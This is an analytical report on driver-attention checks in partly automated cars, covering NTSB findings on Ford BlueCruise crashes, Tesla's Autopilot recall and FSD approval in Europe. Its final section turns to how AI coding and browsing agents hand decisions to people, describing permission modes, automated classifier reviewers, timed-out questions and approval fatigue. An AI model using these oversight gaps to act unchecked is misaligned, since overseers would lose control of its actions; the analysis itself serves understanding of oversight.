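The system could distinguish looking at the windscreen from looking at the dashboard fairly precisely, but it treated looking at a phone above the wheel as looking at the road. The camera faces the driver from the steering column, so it cannot see an object between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. It estimates the direction of the driver's gaze, and a phone above the wheel is in much the same direction as the road.

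The test shows that the driver could have used a phone in that position for as long as she liked without an alert, although the match was only approximate because the one volunteer was a man three inches taller than her. It does not prove that she was reading her phone. Her phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash, and neither the NTSB nor the police could examine the phone's contents. The NTSB suggests that she held it there to avoid alerts, but this is speculative because investigators never interviewed her.

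Stricter tests may not fully solve this. Euro NCAP requires a system to detect a phone in several positions around the steering wheel, but according to the NTSB, the highest is below the driver's view through the windscreen. A car could perhaps pass the test and still miss a phone held slightly higher. Systems might work better if they detected the phone or the driver's raised hands as well as measuring her gaze.

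The probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because she was impaired by alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distracted, likely by her phone. The NTSB again attributed the distraction to overreliance on the automation. The contributing factors were her speed and Ford's failure to integrate its speed controls properly with BlueCruise. The NTSB criticised Ford's driver monitoring at length but did not list it as a cause or contributing factor in either crash, though it had done so for Tesla's monitoring in the Mountain View case.

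### Speed and emergency braking

Ford offers a form of cruise control that reads speed limits from road signs and a digital map and adjusts the car's speed to match. Drivers can use BlueCruise without it, and they can set it to allow up to 20 mph over the limit. In Philadelphia, that setting would still have allowed 65 mph past the roadworks.

The NTSB concluded that the feature was off, because the car was going faster than 65 mph. That conclusion assumes that the camera read the temporary 45 mph signs, as it should have. The car's map still gave the limit as 55 mph, and a car relying on the map could have gone up to 75 mph. Ford did not design any of the recorders to store whether the feature was on, so nobody can check. Either way, Ford's software allowed a car under its control to travel 27 mph over the limit in a work zone.

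BlueCruise works at up to 113 mph in the mode that requires hands on the wheel. This limit did not contribute to either crash, but the NTSB called it clearly excessive because emergency braking systems cannot be expected to work effectively at that speed.

Drivers can also switch off automatic emergency braking and keep using BlueCruise until they next restart the car. Neither driver had done this, so a ban on switching it off would not have prevented these crashes. The objection to allowing it is that drivers can remove a layer of protection just when they are likely to be paying less attention.

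Emergency braking was on in both cars but did not engage in either. The Philadelphia car registered a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact and gave it a confidence score of zero, but braking required the maximum score of five. The car requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help. Ford told investigators that it did not expect current systems using radar and cameras to react to a stationary car at high speed in the dark. According to the owner's manual, emergency braking could detect stationary vehicles and worked up to the car's top speed, but darkness could reduce its performance.

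A new federal standard should improve this. Most new cars sold from September 2029 must be able to avoid a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph, including at night, and must at least begin braking at up to 90 mph. A car that met the standard and was travelling at 45 mph would have had to stop before hitting the Elantra. The standard does not specify how much a car must slow down at the speed of the San Antonio crash. The NTSB estimates that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph if it started braking hard at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. In one study of rear-end crashes, the estimated chance of serious or fatal injury was about 76 per cent at 74 mph and under 1 per cent at 39 mph.

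### What became of the recommendations

The NTSB grades replies to its recommendations as acceptable or unacceptable, and it can close a recommendation that a newer one has replaced. The table shows the NTSB's status for each of the main recommendations as of March 2026.

| Year | What the NTSB asked for | Recipient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | A better test of engagement than force on the wheel | Six carmakers, not including Ford | Still open; five acceptable responses, one unacceptable |
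| 2017 | Standard data on automation in crashes | Department of Transportation, NHTSA | No recording rule; closed as unacceptable |
| 2020 | Performance standards for driver monitoring | NHTSA, SAE | No standard; closed as acceptable for NHTSA, unacceptable for SAE |
| 2020 | Compulsory monitoring that meets those standards | NHTSA | No rule; closed as acceptable |
| 2022 | Detection of drivers impaired by alcohol | NHTSA | No rule; still open, and repeated in 2026 |

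Carmakers have done more on driver monitoring than the regulator, NHTSA. Five of the six gave the NTSB acceptable responses, and Ford, which made no Level 2 cars when the NTSB first asked, included a camera when it began making them. NHTSA has done research but has not written a rule. In 2025 it told investigators that SAE had shown little interest in working on monitoring standards and that the agency had enough expertise to write them alone.

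The NTSB's grade of "acceptable" seems generous, given that there is still no sign of a draft six years after it asked for a standard. The NTSB was harsher about crash data, classifying the response to its new recommendation on recording as unacceptable in the same report that issued the recommendation.

NHTSA has also missed a deadline set by Congress. A 2021 law gave the Department of Transportation three years to require all new passenger cars to have technology that prevents impaired driving. NHTSA asked for public comments in January 2024 and received more than 18,000. It expected to finish analysing them in November 2026, but had given no date for a proposed rule. This delay may matter more than any weakness in the gaze timer, since alcohol was involved in about 30 per cent of American road deaths between 2020 and 2023.

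The NTSB's 2026 recommendations describe what driver monitoring should do in more detail than the earlier ones. The NTSB asked NHTSA to require systems that warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up over time, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it, and time their alerts to keep the time spent looking away as short as possible. It asked Ford to make the same changes without waiting for a rule, to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and to set tighter limits on speeding. It wrote to Ford and both agencies on 14 April, requesting answers within 90 days.

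The NTSB's requests to Ford cover only new vehicles. If Ford did only what the NTSB asked, the Mach-Es already on the road would keep the timer that a 0.2-second glance can reset. NHTSA, which has its own investigation, is responsible for deciding whether existing cars need a fix.

The NTSB also wants the Department of Transportation to issue guidelines for Level 2 systems that keep drivers involved by design. Research that the NTSB cites suggests two reasons to try this. Drivers stay more engaged when they share the steering with a system that centres the car less precisely, perhaps because they can feel that it needs their help. Owners' beliefs about their cars also vary by make. In an IIHS survey, the share comfortable treating their Level 2 system as self-driving ranged from 12 per cent for one manufacturer to 52 per cent for another. Homendy herself often uses adaptive cruise control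 in her Subaru, but leaves lane centring off because she knows she would get distracted.

### Ford's reply

Ford spokesperson Amy Mast said in a statement quoted by ArcaMax that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". She called alcohol impairment "a key factor in these incidents" and said that Ford would seriously consider the recommendations.

The first point is largely fair, except that the San Antonio car failed to record BlueCruise data. Investigators found no mechanical fault in either car, and the driver monitoring seems to have worked as Ford intended. But this doesn't answer the NTSB's criticism, which concerns the design. Because a 0.2-second glance resets the timer, the system can work as designed and still not respond to a driver who spends four seconds out of five looking at a screen.

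In San Antonio, the driver of the stopped Honda had been drinking, and police saw no sign of intoxication in the Ford's driver. Ford was more exact in a version of its statement reported by the journalist David Shepardson, which said the Mach-E driver was impaired in one of the two crashes. Alcohol explains much of the Philadelphia crash, but in San Antonio it may explain only why the Honda had stopped.

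Ford's advertising may not have helped. Fortune (2026) describes a commercial in which a mother in the driver's seat closes her eyes and pretends to conduct a symphony while she talks to her children in the back. Closing her eyes for five seconds would set off the alert that Ford built to prevent this behavior. There is no evidence that either driver had seen the commercial, and the NTSB does not think that ignorance of the system's limits played a part in these crashes.

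The next version of BlueCruise will show how seriously Ford has taken the recommendations. It will arrive in 2027 in a pickup called the Fathom and will drive from motorway on-ramp to off-ramp while the driver supervises, Levin reports in *Ford's Next-Generation Hands-Free System Aims To Take On Tesla FSD*. Because it will handle more of the journey, drivers will have fewer reasons to look up, and it will need better monitoring than the current system.

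### Why these cases cannot give a crash rate

The NTSB investigates a small number of crashes and chooses them partly because automation was involved. It learned of the Philadelphia crash when a state trooper asked whether it had any experience with BlueCruise. It does not investigate trips on which the system prevented a crash or nothing happened. Its investigations can therefore show how a safeguard fails, as the phone test did, but not how often.

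They also cannot show what would have happened without the automation. The Philadelphia driver had drunk so much that she might well have hit the Elantra while steering by hand. Sometimes the system was on but not in full control. In another Texas case, a Tesla Model 3 hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, overriding Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

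Manufacturers' mileage figures do not settle the question either. Ford says its customers have driven a billion hands-free miles with BlueCruise (Dnistran, *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*). About 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024 over roughly 3.3 trillion miles of driving, or about 12 deaths per billion miles. Three people died in the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes, so BlueCruise might seem four times as safe as ordinary driving.

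That comparison would be badly misleading. Hands-free BlueCruise works only in fairly new cars and on limited-access highways, which have far fewer deaths per mile than other roads. The three deaths are also a minimum, because Ford learned of both crashes by chance and could have missed others. A fair comparison would need the number of crashes in similar cars on the same roads, with the system on and off. Cicchino's study came closer to this than a crash investigation can, and it found no convincing benefit.

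## How regulators have enforced driver-engagement requirements

The United States has no federal standard for driver monitoring, so NHTSA can act against a weak attention check only by treating it as a safety defect. It did this with Tesla's Autopilot in a case that began in 2021 and has not clearly ended. European authorities must decide whether to approve a system before it goes on sale, and in 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, made that decision for a more capable Tesla system.

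### The Autopilot crashes

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in August 2021 because Teslas using Autopilot had hit emergency vehicles attending earlier crashes. A parked fire engine with flashing lights is easy to see, so these crashes suggested that the drivers had stopped watching the road. In June 2022 NHTSA moved to an engineering analysis, a deeper stage that typically comes before a recall, and broadened its investigation to ask whether Autopilot was making drivers worse at supervising the system.

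Investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which, according to initial reports, the driver had been using Autopilot. For the 446 crashes from January 2018 to August 2022, they studied onboard video, event data recorders and vehicle logs. Tesla reported the other 510 under the Standing General Order over the following year. Investigators had video or logs for only some of these, so they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts.

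NHTSA then set aside 489 crashes because there was too little data, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash involved a test version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (75 crashes). The agency's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) divides the remaining 467 into three types.

| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
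| The car lost its grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver's steering switched off Autopilot's steering, but cruise control stayed on | 111 | 0 |

The emergency-vehicle crashes belong to the first type. In 109 of these frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for at least ten in 19. Five seconds was the shorter of the two warnings in Gold and colleagues' experiment. In 82 per cent of the 135 crashes where investigators could reconstruct the driver's response, the driver had not braked or had braked less than a second before impact.

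In one of the fatal crashes, in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Model Y hit the side of a truck turning across its path, much as in the Williston and Delray Beach crashes. In North Carolina in March 2023, another Model Y travelling at highway speed seriously injured a child getting off a school bus.

The drivers in these crashes had satisfied Tesla's checks on their engagement. NHTSA's evidence suggested that a driver could pass these checks and still fail to notice a truck across the road. Tesla could have argued that the drivers were at fault if they had been defeating the checks, for example by hanging a weight on the wheel.

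NHTSA could tell how long a hazard was visible, but usually not whether the driver was looking at it. Some drivers may have been looking straight at the hazard, as in the Volvo experiment, so a better attention check would probably not have prevented all of these crashes. NHTSA also could not be sure of the crash rate, because Tesla mostly received automatic crash data only when an airbag or similar device deployed, and airbags deploy in 18 per cent of crashes reported to the police.

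The third type of crash had more to do with confusion than with inattention. In the competing systems that NHTSA tested, lane centring paused when a driver steered round a pothole, then resumed. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched its own steering off, while cruise control maintained the car's speed. A driver who had turned the wheel without meaning to take over could be left in a car that nobody was steering. Of the 55 such crashes in the group that investigators studied most closely, 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode Autopilot's steering. The other 12 might have fallen outside Regulation 171's five-second reporting window.

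NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier for combining a weak check on driver engagement with a capable system that was easy to switch on. It also criticised the name Autopilot for suggesting that the driver is not in control, whereas competitors mostly used words like "assist". NHTSA concluded in *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) that foreseeable misuse had played an apparent role in at least 13 fatal crashes. Because the misuse was foreseeable, Tesla should have designed the system to account for it.

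### The recall

On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, covering every model it had made with any version of Autopilot. It accepted that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy, recall 23V-838, was a software update with several parts:

- more prominent visual warnings
- a simpler way of switching the steering feature on and off, so that drivers would be less likely to mistake which mode the car was in
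- extra checks when a driver switched the feature on, used it away from controlled-access highways, or approached traffic lights and stop signs
- suspension from the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were paying attention

Teslarati quotes Tesla's description of the last two. The suspension was aimed at drivers like George McGee, who had 23 strikeouts. But the NTSB had asked Tesla in 2017 to confine Autopilot to suitable roads, and Tesla did not do so. It added checks for drivers who used the system elsewhere, and it kept the name Autopilot.

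The update reached cars quickly because Tesla could send it over the air. About 90 per cent had it by the end of March 2024, according to Tesla's first quarterly report. By the end of 2025, 2,007,492 cars had it, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That was 98.8 per cent, compared with the 67 per cent typical of older recalls.

### Whether the remedy worked

On 25 April 2024, NHTSA closed the investigation and opened a recall query to find out whether the remedy had fixed the defect. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of the same three types in cars that already had the update. None caused a reported injury. NHTSA had also tested some updated cars and found the early results worrying.

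Twenty crashes in the four and a half months after the recall are weak evidence that the remedy failed. NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of these types in the year to August 2023, or about 17 a month, so twenty would be a considerable improvement if the two figures were comparable. They are not really comparable, because many cars received the update partway through the later period and NHTSA needed only enough crashes to justify a query.

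A more serious complaint was that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and a driver could easily reverse it, as Tesla had told NHTSA. An optional safeguard may help owners who worry about being distracted, but the drivers in these crashes had trusted Autopilot too much, and such drivers are the least likely to choose a stricter setting. The completion rate of 98.8 per cent counts the cars that received the software, whether or not their drivers were using all of it.

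NHTSA also asked why Tesla had released later updates that seemed to address the same problems without making them part of the recall. A recall requires the maker to notify owners and report its progress, and it gives NHTSA a defined remedy to test. If the maker keeps changing the software outside the recall, it is harder to tell which version is supposed to have fixed the defect.

As of early December 2026, more than two and a half years after the query opened, NHTSA does not appear to have published a decision on it. The case has lasted over five years without a public answer on whether the new checks keep drivers engaged.

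### Later American investigations

Three more investigations concern whether drivers can supervise a Level 2 system. The table shows the latest known stage of each.

| Subject | Opened | Cars covered | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford BlueCruise | April 2024 | About 129,000 | Engineering analysis since January 2025 |
| Full Self-Driving in poor visibility | October 2024 | 3,203,754 | Engineering analysis since March 2026 |
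| Full Self-Driving and traffic violations | October 2025 | 2,882,566 | Preliminary evaluation |

NHTSA opened its BlueCruise investigation after the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes. The investigation had not led to a recall when the NTSB reported on the crashes in 2026.

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is Tesla's more capable Level 2 system, which also drives on city streets. It relies entirely on cameras, and glare, fog or dust can obscure their view. The car is supposed to detect this and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which it gave no warning or warned too late. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA is examining six more incidents.

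The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it the following June and began work the next day on a better way of detecting poor visibility. According to Tesla's analysis, the improvement might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. There may have been more than nine, because Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data had kept it from identifying all the crashes consistently. Senator Markey's office has also said that Tesla receives no data from a crash severe enough to destroy the car's transmitter.

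In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks how long the system takes to detect a loss of visibility, how soon after that it alerts the driver, and how long after the alert it switches off. Level 3 cars must meet Regulation 157's minimum for an interval similar to this last one before they can be sold, whereas NHTSA had to ask Tesla for its figures after nine crashes.

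NHTSA also wanted to know why, in 2024, Tesla changed the alert for degraded FSD performance from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla may have had a good reason, since drivers learn to ignore an alarm that sounds too often. But a driver looking away from the screen will miss a silent message, and Tesla made the change when NHTSA already had doubts about its Autopilot warnings.

Another request concerns the accuracy of each of 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk. When a user asked whether he could text while FSD was driving, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". He also shared a video in which a driver makes an espresso, leans back out of reach of the wheel and talks about taking a nap. These posts are hard to reconcile with Tesla's position that FSD requires a fully attentive driver at all times.

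Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. The company asked for six more weeks on eight of them, including those on driver alerts and on the crashes, and NHTSA extended the deadline for those eight to 23 September, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026).

The investigation into traffic violations began with 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In most, a car drove through a red light or moved into a lane of oncoming traffic. Some cars stopped properly at a red light, then set off before it changed. According to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), the agency is looking at whether drivers had enough warning or time to intervene.

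This goes further than the Autopilot case, in which NHTSA assumed that an attentive driver could have prevented most of the crashes. Even an attentive driver waiting at a red light has no reason to expect her car to pull out into the junction. By the time she understands what it is doing, she may be in front of another car. If NHTSA finds that this happens often enough, attention checks would not be a sufficient remedy, and Tesla would have to change how the car drives or how it warns the driver of what it will do next.

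Tesla has been slow to supply evidence in this case too. In January 2026 it told NHTSA that it still had 8,313 records to read by hand and that answering three large requests in quick succession was unduly burdensome (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA granted a further extension in February. Tesla's complaint is understandable, but NHTSA made three requests because it had three investigations open.

NHTSA sometimes decides that a problem is too small to pursue. In April 2026 it closed a case on a feature that lets owners move a parked Tesla by phone. It had found about 100 crashes but no injuries, and Tesla had improved the software, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). In July it closed a case on unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles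 over unexpected braking* (2026). It had opened that case in 2022 and took about four years to conclude that no recall was necessary.

### California's case over Tesla's marketing

In 2022 California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading buyers by using the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving in its advertising. An administrative judge agreed, and proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state. In December 2025 the department adopted the finding but delayed the penalty to give Tesla time to change its marketing. It reportedly dropped the suspension in February 2026, after Tesla stopped using the name Autopilot to sell cars in California.

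The case took more than three years to change a few words, and a driver who has used the system for months has probably formed her own view of what it can do. But NHTSA had criticised the same name in 2024 without getting Tesla to change it. The department had more leverage because Tesla needed a licence to keep selling cars in a very large market.

### The Dutch approval

RDW approved FSD on 10 April 2026, after more than 18 months of testing. Regulation 171 covers parts of the system. For the parts that existing rules do not allow, Tesla used the Article 39 exemption, as Ford had for BlueCruise. An applicant for this exemption has to produce evidence that its technology is at least as safe as the current rules require, whereas in an American defect case the burden of producing evidence falls on NHTSA.

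Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla's programme included 1.6 million kilometres on European roads, over 4,500 track scenarios and more than 13,000 rides with customers on board. RDW itself tested the system for more than 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads. It also compared data from European test cars using FSD with data from recent Teslas without it, and had its own experts check Tesla's statistics, according to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*.

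This is far more scrutiny than any American authority gave FSD before customers used it. The comparison between the two groups of Teslas may still make the system look better than it is. Tesla's own drivers carried out the trials in Finland. If people like them drove most of the test cars in RDW's data, the results would be weak evidence about an ordinary owner who has used FSD every day for two months, and whose attention may have slipped as it did among the IIHS's volunteers.

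RDW also reported that nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands by mid-June "without any relevant incidents", but it did not explain what makes an incident relevant. If it means a death, the report offers little reassurance, because the most likely number of deaths over that distance was zero with or without FSD. At the American rate of about 12 deaths per billion miles, ordinary driving would cause about 0.2 deaths over the same distance, and Dutch roads are safer than American ones.

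RDW seems to have become more cautious about its conclusion. In April it wrote that strict monitoring made FSD safer than other driver-assistance systems, but by June it described FSD as "at least as safe", which is enough to meet the legal test. Between the two statements, the European Transport Safety Council sent RDW nine questions, set out in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). It asked for the evidence of a safety benefit, and whether the car could tell if a driver's hands were free when she was holding a phone. It also asked how RDW had assessed overreliance after weeks or months of use, and whether RDW had known about NHTSA's two FSD investigations.

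RDW answered some of this in general terms but says that commercial confidentiality limits what it can publish. It also warns that the European and American versions of FSD use different software and are not comparable. That is a fair reason not to assume that European cars will run red lights, and also not to accept Tesla's American mileage as evidence that the European version is safe.

Under the approval, Tesla must report to RDW every month instead of the usual once a year, and RDW can investigate further or impose measures on the company. The car monitors the driver's eyes and whether her hands are available, and drivers who are persistently inattentive temporarily lose access to the system.

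### What other European countries did

Other EU countries may recognise the Dutch approval or wait for a common decision. Nearly a dozen had recognised it by late November (Faisal, 2026, *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*), and no country was reported to have withdrawn its recognition. In October, Germany's transport minister backed rapid EU-wide approval (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*).

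The strongest objections concern speed. Drivers can set FSD to travel up to 50 per cent above the limit it detects, which would allow 120 km/h on an 80 km/h road. On Finnish motorways, it may not exceed 120 km/h. According to the Miami Herald, the Swedish Transport Administration recommended voting against the system unless Tesla restricted this setting. Tesla defends the setting by arguing that the car may misread a sign and drive too slowly, and that a car keeping strictly to the limit can disrupt faster traffic. Just Auto reported that Estonia had similar worries but recognised the approval because the driver remains responsible, and that Denmark's road authority also stressed the driver's responsibility.

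The driver's responsibility for her speed is a poor answer to this objection. She is also responsible in an ordinary car, but there she has to keep her foot on the accelerator to break the speed limit. With FSD, she can choose the setting once and then stop thinking about it.

The most detailed public assessment comes from Finland's transport agency. Traficom (2026) was positive overall and found that FSD often makes safer decisions than a person. But by June the agency had not decided whether to recognise the approval, because it wanted to be sure Finnish drivers could intervene in time. A driver whose hands are in her lap has to watch the traffic while taking hold of a wheel that may already be turning, and some Teslas have an unusually shaped wheel that may be harder to grip. Traficom was especially concerned about slippery roads and about overtaking where bends and hills block the view.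 I find these concerns more persuasive than a general objection to hands-off driving, because they identify situations that RDW could test.

EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the population. National recognition does not guarantee a vote in favour. Estonia, for example, had recognised the approval without deciding how it would vote. *Tesla repousse encore l'arrivée de son FSD dans l'Union européenne* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the committee did not vote in October, when it had only 25 minutes on its agenda for the subject. *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the committee then postponed its next meeting to 15 December. That meeting is the first at which a vote is possible.

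### Enforcement before and after sale

Manufacturers can argue that requiring approval before sale delays technology that could save lives, and the eight months of meetings since the Dutch decision partly support this. If FSD prevents crashes, drivers in countries still waiting for approval are worse off. But Cicchino's findings on earlier Level 2 systems give little reason to assume that FSD prevents crashes, and RDW has not published the data that might show that it does.

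Enforcement after sale can be slow. Tesla recalled Autopilot 28 months after NHTSA opened its investigation and almost six years after the earliest crashes in the sample. Four of the 13 fatal frontal crashes happened in the final year of the sample, when the investigation had already been running for at least a year. The delay was in establishing that there was a defect and agreeing on a remedy. Once Tesla agreed to one, it updated most of the cars within months.

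NHTSA learned that ordinary owners can satisfy a car's checks for years and still drive into things they had plenty of time to see, which RDW's tests could hardly have shown. It also published its reasoning in enough detail for outsiders to criticise it. RDW had access to evidence earlier and could have refused approval until Tesla supplied what was missing, but other countries and the public have to take much of its analysis on trust. RDW could combine the advantages of both approaches if it uses the monthly reports it gets from Tesla to look for inattentive driving as well as crashes, and publishes what it finds.

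An authority that can refuse permission also has more bargaining power. Tesla offered to rename FSD while its European application was pending, and has since done so. In the American recall, by contrast, Tesla proposed a remedy that was partly optional, and NHTSA questioned it only afterwards. If NHTSA finds a defect in FSD and Tesla refuses a recall, the agency would first convene a panel to decide whether to force one, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*. NHTSA could fine Tesla at most about $139 million for failing to answer its July letter, less than the $243 million that the Benavides jury ordered Tesla to pay over a single crash.

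However, type approval only establishes that a car meets the rule, and the rule may be inadequate. Autopilot was also sold in Europe, under Regulation 79, which required cars to check only that drivers had their hands on the wheel. European authorities approved cars with much the same weakness that NHTSA later treated as a defect, and a manufacturer that has met the rule can reasonably say it did what the authorities asked.

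A manufacturer can also choose which country's authority to approach. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) objects that one national decision could allow hands-off driving in cities across the EU. The other countries get a vote, but by the time they vote, tens of thousands of owners are already using the system, and some lobby for it. A Norwegian official complained about having to answer emails from "misled consumers", according to InsideEVs.

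The December vote could also affect other manufacturers. According to Traficom, if the Commission authorises the exemption, it must then change the general rules to accommodate the new technology, which should take about two years. Any carmaker could then apply to sell a similar system.

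## How AI agents now refer decisions to people, and the rules that apply

Tesla needed RDW's permission before Dutch drivers could use FSD. Most AI agents need no such approval, so each developer decides when its agent must stop and ask a person, and can change those rules in an ordinary software update. Anthropic did so in August 2026, when an automated check replaced the user as the default reviewer of its coding agent's actions on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

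### The parts of an agent handoff

Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, writes and runs software on the user's computer. OpenAI's ChatGPT Work carries out many kinds of longer tasks and can use its own web browser in the cloud. Both have permission settings that determine which actions need a person's approval.

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six settings for Claude Code. In Manual mode, the agent may read files but must ask before most edits, commands and network requests. In plan mode, it researches the task, proposes a plan and normally cannot edit anything until the user approves it. In auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond the request. The loosest setting skips almost every check, and Anthropic recommends it only on isolated machines.

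By default, ChatGPT Work asks the user before it opens a new website, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. The user can instead let it vet addresses itself or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. Separately, it is supposed to ask before taking actions that are hard to reverse or that commit the user to something, such as making a payment, even on a site the user has already allowed.

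Suppose the commuter asks ChatGPT to book a flight. It asks permission to open the airline's website, then pauses so she can sign in through a form that hides her password from the model. It compares flights while she works, and asks for her approval before it pays. If she is in a meeting, it waits, and OpenAI's guide gives no deadline for her answer. The fare may rise during the delay, but waiting is much safer for a browser than for a car on a motorway.

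For connected apps, such as email, ChatGPT requests approval with a card that describes the proposed action. Depending on the app and the account, the user can decline, allow the action once or allow similar actions in future, as OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains. A single click can therefore approve one email and stop ChatGPT from asking about similar ones later.

An agent may also stop because it does not know what the user wants. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* distinguishes requests for permission from clarifying questions, such as which database to use for a new project. In Claude Code, a clarifying question can expire after 60 seconds, five minutes or ten minutes, or can be set never to expire, according to Timonweb's blog post *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again*. When time runs out, the agent proceeds with whichever option is selected in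 the dialog at that moment, according to Classmethod's *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*.

If the person does not reply, the agent continues, whereas under UN Regulation 157 the car stops if the driver does not respond. Continuing without a reply is convenient if the question is about the colour of a button, but choosing the wrong database could take days to undo.

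In Claude Code, if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for permission. If it is running unattended and cannot ask, the blocked action does not run, but the agent continues the task. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can also send its requests to an automated reviewer, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that an action does not run if the review times out.

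Users can also step in without being asked. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says they can interrupt the agent at any point and redirect it. But interrupting the agent cannot recall an email it has already sent. *Safety and approvals*, a guide to a similar agent from the French AI company Mistral, warns that users should consider an action done once it has reached an outside system.

In a takeover, the person does part of the task herself. When ChatGPT gets stuck, it asks her to take over its browser, and she can also request control. Takeovers do not always work. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, the agent sometimes asked the reviewer to take over when the interface had frozen.

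Neither company's current guide describes a check that the person answering a request is paying attention. OpenAI's earlier product, ChatGPT agent, came close with a "watch mode" that required supervision on certain websites and paused if the user became inactive, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer*. OpenAI has since withdrawn that product, according to its *ChatGPT agent* release page. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas* describes a similar pause on sensitive sites in the Atlas browser. The guide to the newer cloud browser mentions no watch mode and says users can close their computer while ChatGPT works.

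### How often people approve, interrupt and get asked

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how people used agents built on Anthropic's models in late 2025 and early 2026. It analyses complete Claude Code sessions and 998,481 individual actions by other companies' agents. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude classify the data instead of reading it themselves.

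People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with about ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1 per cent grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January.

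Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have moved from approving each action to watching it and stepping in when something goes wrong. The reasons for interrupting partly support this. In 32 per cent of interruptions, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, though in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of attention than it looks, because turns without approval requests probably last longer, giving users more time to interrupt, and experienced users may attempt harder tasks. If Anthropic is right about the change, these users have moved from answering requests to supervising continuously, which has its own weaknesses.

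The agent also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason, accounting for 35 per cent of stops, was to offer a choice between approaches, while only 11 per cent were to get approval or confirmation. Anthropic calls stopping to ask an important kind of oversight. However, auto mode, the default since August, encourages Claude to keep working without clarifying questions, so the agent may now ask less often than these figures suggest.

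Among the agents built by other companies, a person appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones. These are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. About 8,000 actions in the sample, or 0.8 per cent, appeared irreversible. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can test the result before they release it. A lawyer or doctor supervising an agent would often find mistakes harder to catch.

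### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue means that people stop reading approval requests closely when they receive many of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposes. The company takes this as a sign that many people approve individual actions by reflex.

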